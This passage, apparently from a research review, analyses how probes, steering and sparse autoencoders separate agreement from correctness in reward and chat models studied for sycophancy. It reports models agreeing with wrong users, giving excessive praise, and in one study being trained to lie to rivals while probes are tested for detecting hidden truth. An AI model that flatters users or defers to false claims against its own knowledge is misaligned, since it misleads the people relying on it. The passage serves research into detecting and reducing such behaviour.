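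The probe transferred to questions from a political quiz, which were not in the training data. It scored sycophantic answers 2.9 points higher on average than non-sycophantic ones, and the gap was 3.2 for feedback on new poems. These points are log-odds, so 2.9 points multiply the probe's odds of "sycophantic" by about 18. An average gap does not show how often the probe ranks a pair correctly. More importantly, political opinions and judgements of poems have no correct answer, so although the probe detects agreement in new settings, these tests can't show whether it distinguishes agreement with a wrong user from agreement with a right one.

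Papadatos and Freedman knew that the probe might have learned plain agreement, and they looked at its output token by token on one answer. The answer responded to a question about whether to stick to one's true values or adapt them to reduce conflict. Words such as "authenticity" and "integrity" got the lowest sycophancy scores. But a probe that detected words about honesty would give the same result, so this example doesn't settle whether the probe learned plain agreement.

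### How the labels determine the direction

None of these papers makes the following calculation, which uses only averages. Each answer gets two coordinates, agreement first and correctness second, each 0 or 1. Sycophantic agreement is (1, 0), genuine agreement (1, 1), correct disagreement (0, 1) and incorrect disagreement (0, 0). Assume that the hidden state moves by a fixed step along one axis when an answer agrees and by a fixed step along another when it is correct, and that the four kinds of answer are equally common.

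Now label the examples as Papadatos and Freedman label the film reviews, with sycophantic agreement on one side and everything else on the other. Difference-in-means gives

$$(1, 0) - \tfrac{1}{3}\big[(1,1) + (0,1) + (0,0)\big] = \left(\tfrac{2}{3}, -\tfrac{2}{3}\right)$$

The table shows the result for other labels too, and the value that each direction assigns to the four kinds of answer.

| Labels | Direction | Genuine agreement | Sycophantic agreement | Correct disagreement | Incorrect disagreement |
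|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree v. disagree | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sycophantic agreement v. the rest | (2/3, −2/3) | 0 | 2/3 | −2/3 | 0 |
| Genuine agreement v. the rest | (2/3, 2/3) | 4/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Agreement with wrong v. right users | (0, −1) | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

A "sycophancy" probe trained on the second labelling is therefore equally an agreement probe and a correctness probe with its sign reversed. It gives genuine agreement the same value as incorrect disagreement. Logistic regression would find the same direction in this idealised case, because the label depends on agreement and incorrectness in the same way.

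Such a probe may still be useful, because subtracting its output from the reward lowers the reward for agreement and raises the reward for correctness. But if the subtraction makes a chat model less sycophantic, that isn't evidence that the reward model represents agreement separately from correctness, since the higher reward for correctness could have caused the improvement.

Even a probe trained on the label "agree or disagree" can pick up correctness. If questions have two options and a share $p$ of users are right, then a share $p$ of the agreeing answers and $1-p$ of the disagreeing answers are correct. The direction, written as (agreement, correctness), is therefore $(1, 2p-1)$. It is pure agreement only when half the users are right, and it becomes $(1, 1)$ if all of them are right and $(1, -1)$ if all of them are wrong.

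The assumption of fixed steps may fail. If the reward model has an additional component for a particular combination, such as agreement with a user who is right, most of these labels will also partly reflect that component.

The algebra also gives a way to check the 94% accuracy. A detector that recognises agreement perfectly but has no information about correctness would, at best, classify all 298 examples outside the film reviews as labelled, because the sycophantic answer there is always the one that goes along with the user. If the four kinds of answer are equally frequent among the 100 film reviews, it would get 75 right and mislabel the 25 cases of genuine agreement. Its overall accuracy would be 373 out of 398, or 93.7%, so the reported accuracy is consistent with a probe that ignores correctness. The paper does not specify the mix of film examples, so the match could be a coincidence.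 Reporting the probe's average output separately for the four kinds of answer would settle this, because a probe that detects only agreement would score genuine and sycophantic agreement alike.

### Removing one direction and probing again

Fein and colleagues asked how many directions a reward model uses to represent a given property. They trained a logistic regression to separate two groups of examples by their final-layer hidden states, removed the direction it had found, and trained a second one on what remained. If a single direction represented the property, the second classifier should do no better than chance.

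They measured success by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen member of the first group gets a higher score than a randomly chosen member of the second. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is chance, and anything below 0.5 means the classifier tends to rank the groups the wrong way round. Unlike accuracy, AUC does not depend on the cutoff between yes and no. The table gives the range across the five reward models.

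| Groups to separate | AUC at first | AUC after removing one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Long v. short answers | 0.837–1.000 | 0.509–0.770 |
| Hedged v. direct answers | 0.812–1.000 | 0.516–0.561 |
| Position of the chosen option | 0.642–0.935 | 0.511–0.539 |
| Writing styles of language models | 0.659–0.850 | 0.534–0.621 |
| Agreement with wrong v. right users | 0.491–0.771 | 0.378–0.534 |

For length, hedging and position, one direction captures most of what a linear classifier can find. The clearest exception is length in Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, where the AUC falls only from 1.000 to 0.770. Even the first probe poorly separates agreement with wrong users from agreement with right users. Fein and colleagues take this as support for classing sycophancy as a "high-complexity" bias, which a simple linear correction can't fix. The boundary is not sharp, since position in Skywork-Llama-8B has a first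 AUC of only 0.642, below the 0.771 for the sycophancy contrast in Skywork-Qwen-8B.

The last row of the table compares incorrect answers with correct ones, all of which agree with the user, so it does not measure agreement. In the coordinates above, the contrast is (0, −1). A low AUC means that the classifier can't easily tell these incorrect and correct answers apart. The reward model could still have a single, clean direction for agreement, but this test could not have found it because it included no disagreeing answers. Fein and colleagues infer from the low values that the two kinds of agreement share a direction. To try to remove sycophancy from the reward, they built a different probe, which contrasts agreement with disagreement.

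If the contrast measures correctness, reward models with a higher AUC should resist wrong users better. They mostly do.

| Reward model | AUC, agreement with wrong v. right users | Agrees with a wrong user |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.771 | 23.7% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.613 | 30.8% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.606 | 58.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.566 | 43.1% |
| DeBERTa | 0.491 | 63.3% |

Only AllenAI-Llama-8B and Skywork-Qwen-0.6B are out of order. Five models are too few to establish a relationship, and general quality could explain both columns. DeBERTa's AUC is unsurprising because the model barely distinguishes correct from incorrect answers in any test.

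### Reconciling 94% with 0.6

Differences in labels explain much of the apparent conflict between the two studies, one of which found sycophancy easy to read and the other hard. Agreement varies in nearly all of Papadatos and Freedman's comparisons, while the iterated test keeps agreement constant and varies only correctness. Both results could hold in the same reward model if agreement is easy to read and correctness is not.

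The choice of layer probably contributes. Papadatos and Freedman got more than 90% only at layers 12 to 25, which excludes the final layer of both their reward models. Fein and colleagues probed the final layer. Yet length and hedging were perfectly separable there in some models, so the final layer does not obscure every feature.

To find where in the network preferences form, Nadaf took 200 pairs of answers in which one was correct and projected each layer's hidden state onto the reward head. The measure was the layer at which the gap between the two answers reached half its final size. On average, this was 91% of the way through the layers in Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and 64% in ArmoRM, where it varied widely between pairs. These figures show where correctness appears along the direction the reward head uses. Earlier layers may already represent correctness along another direction, which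 a probe could find but this method would miss.

The age of the reward models is a weaker explanation for the conflict. Papadatos and Freedman's models are older than most of the five in the iterated test, so age would explain it only if the distinction were clearer in older models. But among those five, the oldest has the lowest AUC.

A further difficulty comes from pooling examples across prompts. The final hidden state has to contain the arbitrary offset in each prompt's score. Suppose correctness adds $\kappa$ points to a score, offsets vary between prompts with standard deviation $\sigma_o$, and everything else varies with standard deviation $\sigma_e$. If these variations follow a normal distribution, the reward model's own score separates correct from incorrect answers across prompts with

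$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\kappa}{\sqrt{2(\sigma_o^2 + \sigma_e^2)}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\kappa = 1$, $\sigma_o = 3$ and $\sigma_e = 0.3$, the AUC is 0.59. Within a single prompt the offset cancels, and the same model ranks the correct answer first 99% of the time. An AUC near 0.6 can thus coexist with nearly perfect knowledge of the answers. A probe is free to use other directions than the reward head's, and may find one where prompts differ less, so 0.59 is not a ceiling.

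Fein and colleagues found a gap of this kind when they studied length. An earlier method by Huang and colleagues adjusts rewards according to the overall relation between length and score. It cut the average correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037 when answers to different prompts were pooled. But among answers to the same prompt, the average correlation was about 0.10 before the adjustment and 0.116 after it.

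Comparing answers that agree with a wrong user to answers that agree with a right user requires pooling across prompts, because the user's suggestion is part of the prompt. Other comparisons can be made within a single prompt, and the ones that test additivity in scores also work on hidden states. If the user believes the answer is 5 and the truth is 6, answers of 6 and 7 differ in correctness, while answers of 5 and 7 differ in agreement with the user. Researchers could average the resulting differences in hidden states over many questions.

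*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) applies a similar method to language models that judge computer programs. For each problem with both a passing and a failing program, it subtracts one program's hidden state from the other's, which removes what the two share because they answer the same problem. It then uses principal component analysis to find the direction along which these differences vary most, and sets the sign so that passing programs tend to score higher.

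### When two labels always coincide

Pooling adds noise to a probe, but a confounded label is worse because the probe can look perfect while measuring the wrong thing. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studied an extreme case in chat models that it called "perfect aliasing", where two labels are identical on every training example.

In Jayabahu's game, the system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. On ally trials, the truth and the answer the task calls for are the same, so a probe trained only on those trials could be detecting either. On rival trials the two are opposites, so any probe's AUC for one is exactly 1 minus its AUC for the other.

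Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B, a chat model from Google, by reinforcement learning until it lied to rivals every time. A truth probe trained on ally trials then had an average AUC of 0.006 on rival trials at the final layer. A probe trained on both kinds of trial predicted the secret bit from the same hidden states with an AUC of 1.000, so the first probe's low score doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth. This second probe had about twice as many training examples, so separating the two labels may not account for the whole improvement. The bit also appears explicitly in the prompt, and the probe may be detecting a leftover copy of it.

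The same problem arises in reward models when every user in the training examples is right, because a probe trained to detect correctness may detect agreement instead. Suppose researchers test such a probe on two-option questions where the user is wrong and get an AUC of 0.1 for correctness. The probe's AUC for agreement is then 0.9, since the incorrect answer is always the one that agrees with the user. This result doesn't establish that the user's suggestion changed the model's estimate of the truth, which the model may still represent along a direction that the probe never had to learn.

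In the models where Jayabahu's ally-trained probe failed at the final layer, it had classified truth perfectly at earlier layers. A confounded probe may therefore look sound in the middle of a model and fail at the final layer, even with the same labels.

A related problem arises when researchers retrain the probe for each condition, such as once for neutral prompts and once for prompts with an opinion. In Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu compared a probe trained on the version of the prompt being tested with one trained on a reference version. Both were perfect on new ally trials, but on the same rival trials one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. A difference between conditions may therefore come from the probe rather than the model. Using one fixed probe throughout removes this source of error but can introduce another. When the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities, a probe trained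 on stated bits fell to 0.282 in one test, while retrained probes reached 1.000.

*PAIR* (2026) reports a natural example from language models that work as agents over many steps. What such a model already believes usually matches what is correct, but the two differ after an early mistake. The paper introduces a test set in which some steps are consistent with an earlier error and others repair it. All three probes on hidden states scored at or below chance because they ranked the consistent but incorrect steps above the repairs. A probe on attention patterns, which show where the model draws information from, scored well above chance. The earlier error has much the same role in this test as a user's false belief in a test of sycophancy.

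Carefully constructed examples can break such links. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) appends the word "True" or "False" to an answer and labels the example by whether that word is appropriate. Neither the answer nor the added word determines the label by itself, so a probe that relies on a surface feature such as length can't beat chance. The equivalent for agreement is to use each answer twice, once after a message from a user who believes it and once after a message from a user who believes something else, so that the answer's wording carries no information about the label.

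To probe for agreement and correctness separately, a dataset also needs at least three candidate answers per question, or a mix of right and wrong users. With only two answers and a user who is wrong, the incorrect answer is always the one that agrees with the user.

### Probes for correctness

Existing probes for correctness in reward models do not meet these conditions. The largest comparison, *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), trained linear classifiers on the final-layer hidden state at the last token of an answer. The classifiers covered six qualities, including helpfulness, verbosity and correctness, but not agreement with the user. The correctness labels came from HelpSteer, a dataset of rated answers, with 12,996 examples for training and 1,038 for testing.

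The classifier with two labels, correct and incorrect, was 72.6% accurate on GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, compared with 69.4% for a baseline built on the same chat model. On RM-Mistral-7B it was 74.5% accurate, compared with 62.5% for its baseline. Huo and colleagues conclude that training on preferences makes such qualities easier to read from the hidden states.

The paper lacks a necessary baseline, the accuracy of a classifier that always gives the most common label. There are signs that some of the paper's classifiers did that. UltraRM and RM-Gemma-2B, two quite different reward models, have the same six accuracies to within 0.1 points, though mostly for different qualities. RM-Gemma-2B and RM-Mistral-7B also have the same accuracy for correctness, 74.5%. If 74.5% is the share of test answers with the more common label, no reward model in the main comparison did better on correctness than a constant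 guess.

Huo and colleagues also trained ten reward models and used each to train a chat model. For every quality, the classifier's accuracy correlated at more than 0.8 with how often the resulting chat model's answers beat the starting model's. Probing could therefore be a useful predictor, but the ten reward models were trained on different amounts of preference data, from 50,000 to 400,000 comparisons, and more data could improve both the hidden states and the chat models without one causing the other.

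Nadaf compared six directions, including one for agreement, with the reward head of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B. The agreement direction had the highest cosine with the reward head, 0.340, versus about 0.02 expected for random directions. In ArmoRM, whose 19 outputs Nadaf averaged into a single direction, the agreement direction's cosine was 0.074.

The Skywork cosine of 0.340 probably overstates how much the reward head favours agreement. The other five cosines are all between 0.245 and 0.323, and they include both confidence and hedging. These are close to opposites, so a reward head that favours one should disfavour the other. The example pairs behind all six directions probably share some other difference, such as length or general quality, that raises all six cosines.

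The correctness direction also overlaps with directions for other qualities. Nadaf computed directions for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity, and in the Skywork model the cosines between them ranged from 0.534 to 0.917. Each direction probably separates preferred answers from rejected ones, in which case all four contain whatever preferred answers have in common. A correctness direction made this way may mostly reflect the reward model's overall preference, which favours 5 when the user insists on 5, so it can't show whether the model still represents 6 as the right answer.

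## What chat models show about agreement, correctness and praise

Any distinction a reward model makes between agreement and correctness may come from the chat model it is built on. Chat models are also easier to test, because steering one changes the text it writes. Vennemeyer and colleagues tested five, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS families. They asked whether agreeing with a user who is wrong, agreeing with a user who is right and praising the user depend on one internal mechanism or several.

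### Directions for two kinds of agreement and for praise

The questions came from nine simple datasets. One has 8,000 arithmetic items such as 18 − 12. The other eight have about 4,000 items each and cover topics such as which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means and which of two numbers is larger. For each item, the researchers independently varied whether the user's claim was true and whether the answer praised the user. The users introduced themselves as professors, so that calling them brilliant for a simple subtraction would be clearly undeserved. Some answers contained lukewarm remarks such as "That's a passable question", so that the praise direction would not simply detect any comment on the user.

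A question counted as one the model already knew only if the correct answer was at least about 2.7 times as probable as the runner-up and appeared in at least 40 of 50 sampled answers. On questions that pass this filter, models almost never agree with a wrong user unprompted, so most of the sycophantic examples must be answers that the researchers supplied and the model only read.

Vennemeyer and colleagues took the hidden state at the end of each answer and computed a difference-in-means direction for each behaviour in each dataset. For each behaviour, they then extracted the main direction the nine datasets shared. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement are nearly identical in layers 2 to 10, with a cosine of about 0.99. The cosine falls to about 0.07 by layer 25 and partly recovers from layer 30 onward. The praise direction's cosine with each of the other two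 stays below 0.2 in all layers. The other four models show the same pattern.

In a classification test on Llama-3.3-70B, the directions in layers 5 to 20 identified 99.8% of disagreeing answers as disagreement, but they correctly sorted agreeing answers into warranted and unwarranted agreement only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. In layers 65 to 80, they sorted 93% of agreeing answers correctly. The early layers therefore separate agreement from disagreement, but the distinction between warranted and unwarranted agreement becomes clear only in later layers.

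### Steering one behaviour at a time

Vennemeyer and colleagues tested whether the model uses these directions separately by adding each one to the hidden state and counting how often each behaviour occurred. They measured praise by having the model complete the words "you are" and grading the adjective with a classifier. The table gives the change in the targeted behaviour and the largest change in either of the others (the side effect), in percentage points averaged over layers. The last column gives the share of layers where the target moved by at least 3 points and at least three times as much as the side effect, with side effects below 1 point counted as 1.

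| Model | Steered direction | Change in target | Largest side effect | Selective layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 | 54% |
| | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 | 31% |
| | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 | 35% |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 | 25% |
| | Genuine agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 | 17% |
| | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 | 41% |
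| | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 | 28% |
| | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 | 63% |

Two harder tests on Qwen3-30B gave weaker effects in the same direction. The first used TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. Before steering, the model agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of its outputs and with true claims in 6.2%. Subtracting the sycophantic direction lowered agreement with misinformation by 4.5 points and agreement with true claims by 0.2. Adding the genuine direction raised agreement with true claims by 2.9 points and agreement with misinformation by 0.9. The second test used SYCON-Bench, where a user presses a false assumption over several turns. Adding the sycophantic direction made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier on a scale from 0 to 5, while adding the genuine direction changed this by 0.02. The two directions differed much less in how often they made the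 model reverse its position, with the sycophantic direction adding 0.14 reversals and the genuine direction adding 0.10.

### Two plain axes would give the same picture

Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that sycophantic and genuine agreement have distinct representations, but a simpler account fits the same numbers. In this account, the model has one axis for agreement and a perpendicular axis for correctness, with nothing specific to sycophancy. Agreeing moves the hidden state by a distance $a$ along the first axis, and being correct moves it by $k$ along the second.

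What this predicts depends on the comparison classes. The paper compares each behaviour with all the examples that lack it, so the class opposite sycophantic agreement contains genuine agreement as well as disagreement. The Llama-3.3-70B test has 10,000 answers of each agreeing kind and 20,000 disagreeing ones, which fits equal numbers in the four cells of the grid. By the labelling algebra worked out for linear probes, the sycophantic direction is then proportional to $(a, -k)$ and the genuine direction to $(a, k)$, and the cosine between them is

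$$\frac{a^2 - k^2}{a^2 + k^2}$$

Before the hidden state reflects whether the answer is correct, $k$ is near 0 and the cosine is near 1. Once correctness shifts the hidden state about as far as agreement does, the cosine is near 0. The reported cosines of 0.99 and 0.07 correspond to $k = 0.07a$ and $k = 0.93a$. The partial realignment from layer 30 would mean that $k$ has shrunk relative to $a$. These results depend little on the exact mix of examples, because comparing agreement with wrong users only to disagreement with wrong users, and doing the same for right users, gives the same two directions.

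The probe results from early layers are also consistent with an axis that detects agreement but not correctness. If it detected agreement perfectly, such an axis would rank sycophantic answers above both kinds of disagreeing answers and tie them with genuine agreement, giving an AUC of 0.83. Vennemeyer and colleagues report AUCs of roughly 0.6 to 0.8 for layers 5 to 15.

The steering results do not settle the matter either, because two axes, one for agreement and one for correctness, can produce selective steering of both kinds of agreement. Let $\alpha$ and $\kappa$ again be the points an answer gains for agreement and correctness, so that the correct answer leads by $\kappa - \alpha$ when the user is wrong and by $\kappa + \alpha$ when the user is right. Adding the sycophantic direction raises $\alpha$ and lowers $\kappa$. If both change by the same amount $s$, the lead shrinks by $2s$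 when the user is wrong and does not change when the user is right. Subtracting the genuine direction lowers both $\alpha$ and $\kappa$. If each falls by $s$, the lead shrinks by $2s$ when the user is right and does not change when the user is wrong.

A single agreement axis could also produce the results on the controlled datasets. Before steering, the model agreed with every user who was right and none who was wrong, so steering towards agreement could only increase agreement with wrong users, and steering away from it could only reduce agreement with right ones. The TruthfulQA test is more informative because both rates could rise or fall, and steering along the sycophantic direction barely changed genuine agreement. This is evidence against a single axis, but it is equally consistent with two plain axes and with a dedicated mechanism for sycophancy.

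Vennemeyer and colleagues also removed the directions for one behaviour at a time and tested which behaviours they could still detect. In later layers, each behaviour became undetectable only when they removed its own directions. In early layers, removing either kind of agreement made the other harder to detect. Two axes would also produce this pattern, since $(a, -k)$ and $(a, k)$ coincide when $k$ is 0 and are at right angles when $k$ equals $a$.

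A more informative measurement would add the average hidden states for genuine agreement and incorrect disagreement, then subtract those for sycophantic agreement and correct disagreement. If agreement and correctness are two axes whose effects simply add, the result is zero. A clear departure from zero would indicate a third component, but not necessarily sycophancy, because the measurement also compares users who are right with users who are wrong. Jayabahu describes the same structure in the ally-and-rival game, where truth is the exclusive-or of the prescribed answer and the listener's role, so no weighted sum of the two can reproduce it. A model can often judge the user's claim before it reads any answer, so evidence for a sycophancy mechanism would have to go beyond what the hidden state already contains at the end of the user's message.

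The cosine of 0.07 also needs care because two probes can have a cosine near zero and still work on each other's data. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained truth probes on several kinds of statement and found cosines near zero between most pairs, including pairs where one probe worked almost perfectly on the other's data. Hidden states vary mainly along fewer than 200 of their 8,192 dimensions, and differences between probes along the remaining dimensions dominate the ordinary cosine. A cosine that weights each direction by how much the data vary along it predicted transfer almost exactly ($R^2$ of 0.98, against 0.56 for the ordinary cosine). Vennemeyer and colleagues' figures may be less affected, because they used differences between averages, which pick up less noise from those remaining dimensions than logistic regression probes do.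 Recomputing their figures with the weighted cosine would show the size of the effect.

### Praise

The case for praise as a separate feature is stronger. Praise varied independently of both agreement and correctness, so no combination of the two can account for it. The praise direction learned from general claims also changed neither kind of agreement by more than 0.2 points on TruthfulQA. This separation is less surprising, because praise adds words to the answer, whereas sycophantic and genuine agreement can have identical wording.

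Excessive praise is also much more common in some subjects than others. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) measured how far the praise in an answer exceeded what the user's contribution deserved, given its quality and the skill expected of that user. Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised excessively in 41.9% of answers about moral reasoning and 0.3% of answers about chemistry, and GPT-5.4 reached 53.9% on moral reasoning. What counts as excessive is partly a matter of taste, and two experienced teachers agreed only moderately with the researchers' labels (an average kappa of 0.454, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Still, the gap between subjects is large enough that a test built on factual questions would miss most of the flattery. A reward model could stop rewarding false agreement while still rewarding excessive praise.

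### The model's own answer while it defers

If a chat model agrees with a user who is wrong, it may still represent its own answer internally, or the user's claim may have replaced that answer. The same ambiguity arises when we judge a reward model only by its rankings.

A chat model can retain its own position on a contested question even when its advice follows the user's. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, first forced each model to choose a side, then asked it for advice on behalf of users who leaned one way or the other. On public policy, Ministral 14B followed the user's lean almost perfectly, yet a linear probe on its middle layers identified the side the model had chosen with 88% accuracy, against a baseline of 53%. Probes trained on one subject also worked on others, including software choices and social conventions, which makes it less likely that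 they were partly detecting the user's politics. Steering along the probe's direction reversed the advice in two of the three models the team could steer. These results may not extend to factual questions, because a preference about student debt, for example, is neither true nor false.

In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied how a user's stated opinion reaches a model's answer to a factual question. They used questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly when the user gave no opinion but incorrectly when the user named a wrong option. At each layer, they replaced the hidden state at the end of the prompt with the one from the same prompt without the opinion. This began to restore the correct answer at around layer 12. The opinion therefore arrives before the model retrieves an answer, which it only settles on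 from layer 17.

A few attention heads, the units within a layer that copy information from earlier tokens, carry the user's opinion. Disabling them removed most of the sycophancy and reduced accuracy only slightly on questions without an opinion. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the opinion is spread over more heads. Later heads retrieve the answer, and probes on those heads found the correct answer when the prompt contained no opinion and the user's answer when it did. At that point in the network, the user's answer has largely displaced the model's own. The finding still supports adjusting agreeableness and correctness separately, because the agreement originates before the model retrieves facts.

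Models may also come to agree with users through several internal mechanisms. Chen and colleagues found that different heads suppress the original answer when the user only asks "Are you sure?" In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) propose three modes of sycophancy. The modes' internal representations are perfectly separable from layer 14 on, while a classifier given only the text is 57.8% accurate. Each mode responds most strongly to different inputs, so part of that separation may reflect differences in the inputs rather than in how the model comes to agree.

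Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, question whether the mechanism behind sycophancy has anything to do with users. They tested how often models changed an answer when a user, or a source described as trustworthy, suggested another one. Half of the suggestions were correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the suggestions from users and 27% of those from trustworthy sources, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Prompts warning against sycophancy reduced both kinds of change. In open models, removing a tiny set of weights chosen for their role in sycophancy also weakened useful corrections. Telling the model that only an independent grader would see its answer made little difference, which suggests it was not simply trying to please the user.

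These results are compatible with Chen and colleagues' finding, since accuracy on questions without an opinion does not test whether a model can still learn from a reliable source. They also raise the concern that a reward model's "agreement" direction may really track whether an answer adopts claims from the prompt. Penalising that direction could lower the scores of answers that correctly use a document the user supplied.

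### How reliable truth probes are

Much of this evidence depends on probes that detect truth from hidden states, and these probes do worst on sycophantic answers. Ying and colleagues trained probes on plain statements of five kinds, such as definitions and facts about the world, and most worked well across kinds. They then tested the probes on answers in which Llama-3.3-70B agreed with a self-described expert. Some of these answers matched the model's earlier answer and others contradicted it, so agreement was constant and only correctness, judged by the model's earlier answer, varied. The probes had an AUC of about 0.55, close to chance, while a probe trained on these examples exceeded 0.95.

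This is a problem for the two-axis account, because if the model used one correctness axis everywhere, a probe trained on plain statements should have found it here. The expert may have persuaded the model, so that it represented the adopted answer as true. In that case, the specially trained probe may have detected something else, such as a user naming an option that the model had initially rejected. Alternatively, the model may represent correctness differently when it gives in to the user. A probe trained on all the domains together did well on each, so a shared direction exists even though training on one domain does not find it.

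Different tasks also seem to have different correctness directions. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, found cosines below 0.15 between the directions for science questions, school biology and TruthfulQA in two of three small models. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, found little overlap between known "truthful" directions and a direction for abandoning a correct answer under pushback. Their probe on the hidden states of Gemma-3-4B was 99.6% accurate, but steering those states raised the model's accuracy after pushback only from 42.6% to 46.9%. Steering selected attention heads raised it to 53.6%. The probe's high accuracy may come partly from wording, since a model that gives in tends to apologise.

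Surface changes weaken probes even on ordinary facts. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, added typos, reordered sentences and translated them, then trained new probes on the altered text. True and false statements became harder to separate in all four model families. Because the probes had seen the alterations in training, the weakness seems to lie in the representations. In conversation, a probe may track something other than truth. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, trained a probe on first answers and did not retrain it. In Qwen2.5-7B, its output rose on 79 of 80 questions where the model repeated a wrong answer after the user asked again. The pattern did not hold on new questions in four other models.

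Even an accurate probe may add little to what a model's output already shows. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked models whether a conclusion followed from its premises. A model with 0.6 billion parameters answered yes all 1,200 times, while a probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964. But the gap between the model's own scores for "yes" and "no" already had an AUC of 0.887, and moving the cut-off on that gap raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. At 8 billion parameters, the probe's advantage was 0.008. Armstrong and colleagues found a much larger advantage over the output. With 50 labelled examples, their directions chose the right TruthfulQA answer 72% to 81% of the time, compared with 29% to 40% for the models' own probabilities. Part of that lead could come from the style of the answers, since Villuri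 and colleagues found that ten features of the visible text could match or beat probes on answers that models generate freely.

### From chat models to reward models

The main reason to expect the separation to carry over to reward models is that they share pretraining with chat models. The pattern recurs in five chat models from three families, and preference training may mostly reuse features learned in pretraining. The experimental setting is also similar. A reward model reads answers it did not write, as the chat models did with most of the sycophantic examples, and scores them at the last token. In Llama-3.3-70B, the last token also gave the best results, with an AUC for arithmetic of 0.97, compared with 0.68 two tokens earlier.

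These directions may not carry over to reward models, because fine-tuning can rearrange them. Ying and colleagues compared Llama models before and after chat training. Ordinary truth probes became worse at detecting sycophantic answers, with AUC falling from 0.74 to 0.62 in the 70B model and from 0.74 to 0.59 in the 8B model. Training a reward model changes the weights again, with a different objective.

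A further obstacle is that a reward head reads only the last layer. In Qwen3-30B, agreement with wrong users and agreement with right users separate most clearly near layer 25 and partly realign from layer 30. Armstrong and colleagues also found correctness easiest to read between 56% and 70% of the way through the network. Fein and colleagues' final-layer probes did poorly at telling the two kinds of agreement apart, whereas Vennemeyer and colleagues report an AUC above 0.97 in the middle layers of a chat model. The questions and probes differed too, so depth may not explain the whole gap. The late realignment may come from preparing to predict the next word, which a reward model no longer has to do.

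One kind of hidden knowledge should not carry over to reward models. The small model that always answered yes had a badly placed cut-off, but a reward model ranks answers to the same prompt, so an offset shared by all the answers cancels out. If a reward model represents the correct answer and still ranks it below the user's, the cause must be how it weighs or represents the two.

The claim that reward models inherit separate features for agreement and correctness is therefore an inference from chat models. A direct test would compare Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the chat model it is built on, which Vennemeyer and colleagues have studied. Researchers would give both models the same questions, each with a user whose opinion is right or wrong and three candidate answers, and keep only the questions that both models get right when the user gives no opinion. At every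 layer, they would measure within each prompt how far agreement and correctness move the hidden state, and in what directions. They would then steer the reward model at a middle layer and check whether weakening agreement restores the correct ranking when the user is wrong without disturbing it when the user is right. If the two models match through the middle layers and only the reward model loses correctness near the end, the information is present but does not reach the reward head. If they already differ in the middle layers, preference training has changed the representation, and directions taken from the chat model would be unreliable for repairing the reward.

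## Sparse autoencoders applied to reward models

Researchers chose the labels used to find every direction discussed so far, and poorly chosen labels can conflate agreement with correctness. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of features without labels. If a reward model represents agreement and correctness separately, the SAE might learn a separate feature for each, with its own effect on the score.

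### Splitting a score into features

An SAE rebuilds the hidden state from its dictionary entries $d_i$ as $\hat h = \sum_i f_i d_i + b_{\text{dec}}$. An encoder computes the activations:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so most features are inactive on any given text. Each $d_i$ has length 1. Training minimises

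$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes feature activations with weight $\lambda$, which keeps the number of active features low. Some SAEs drop the second term and instead keep only the $k$ largest activations. Neither version of the objective includes a term for reward, users or truth.

Let $\varepsilon = h - \hat h$ be the part of the hidden state that the SAE misses. At the last layer, the score is then

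$$r = \sum_i f_i\,(w_r \cdot d_i) + w_r \cdot \varepsilon + \text{constant}$$

The product $w_r \cdot d_i$ is the feature's alignment with the reward head.

Suppose a user believes that 18 − 12 = 5, and three features differ between the answers 5 and 6. The numbers are invented.

| Feature | Alignment | Activation on 5 | Activation on 6 | Points for 5 | Points for 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the user | 0.6 | 4 | 0 | 2.4 | 0 |
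| Correct result | 0.5 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2.0 |
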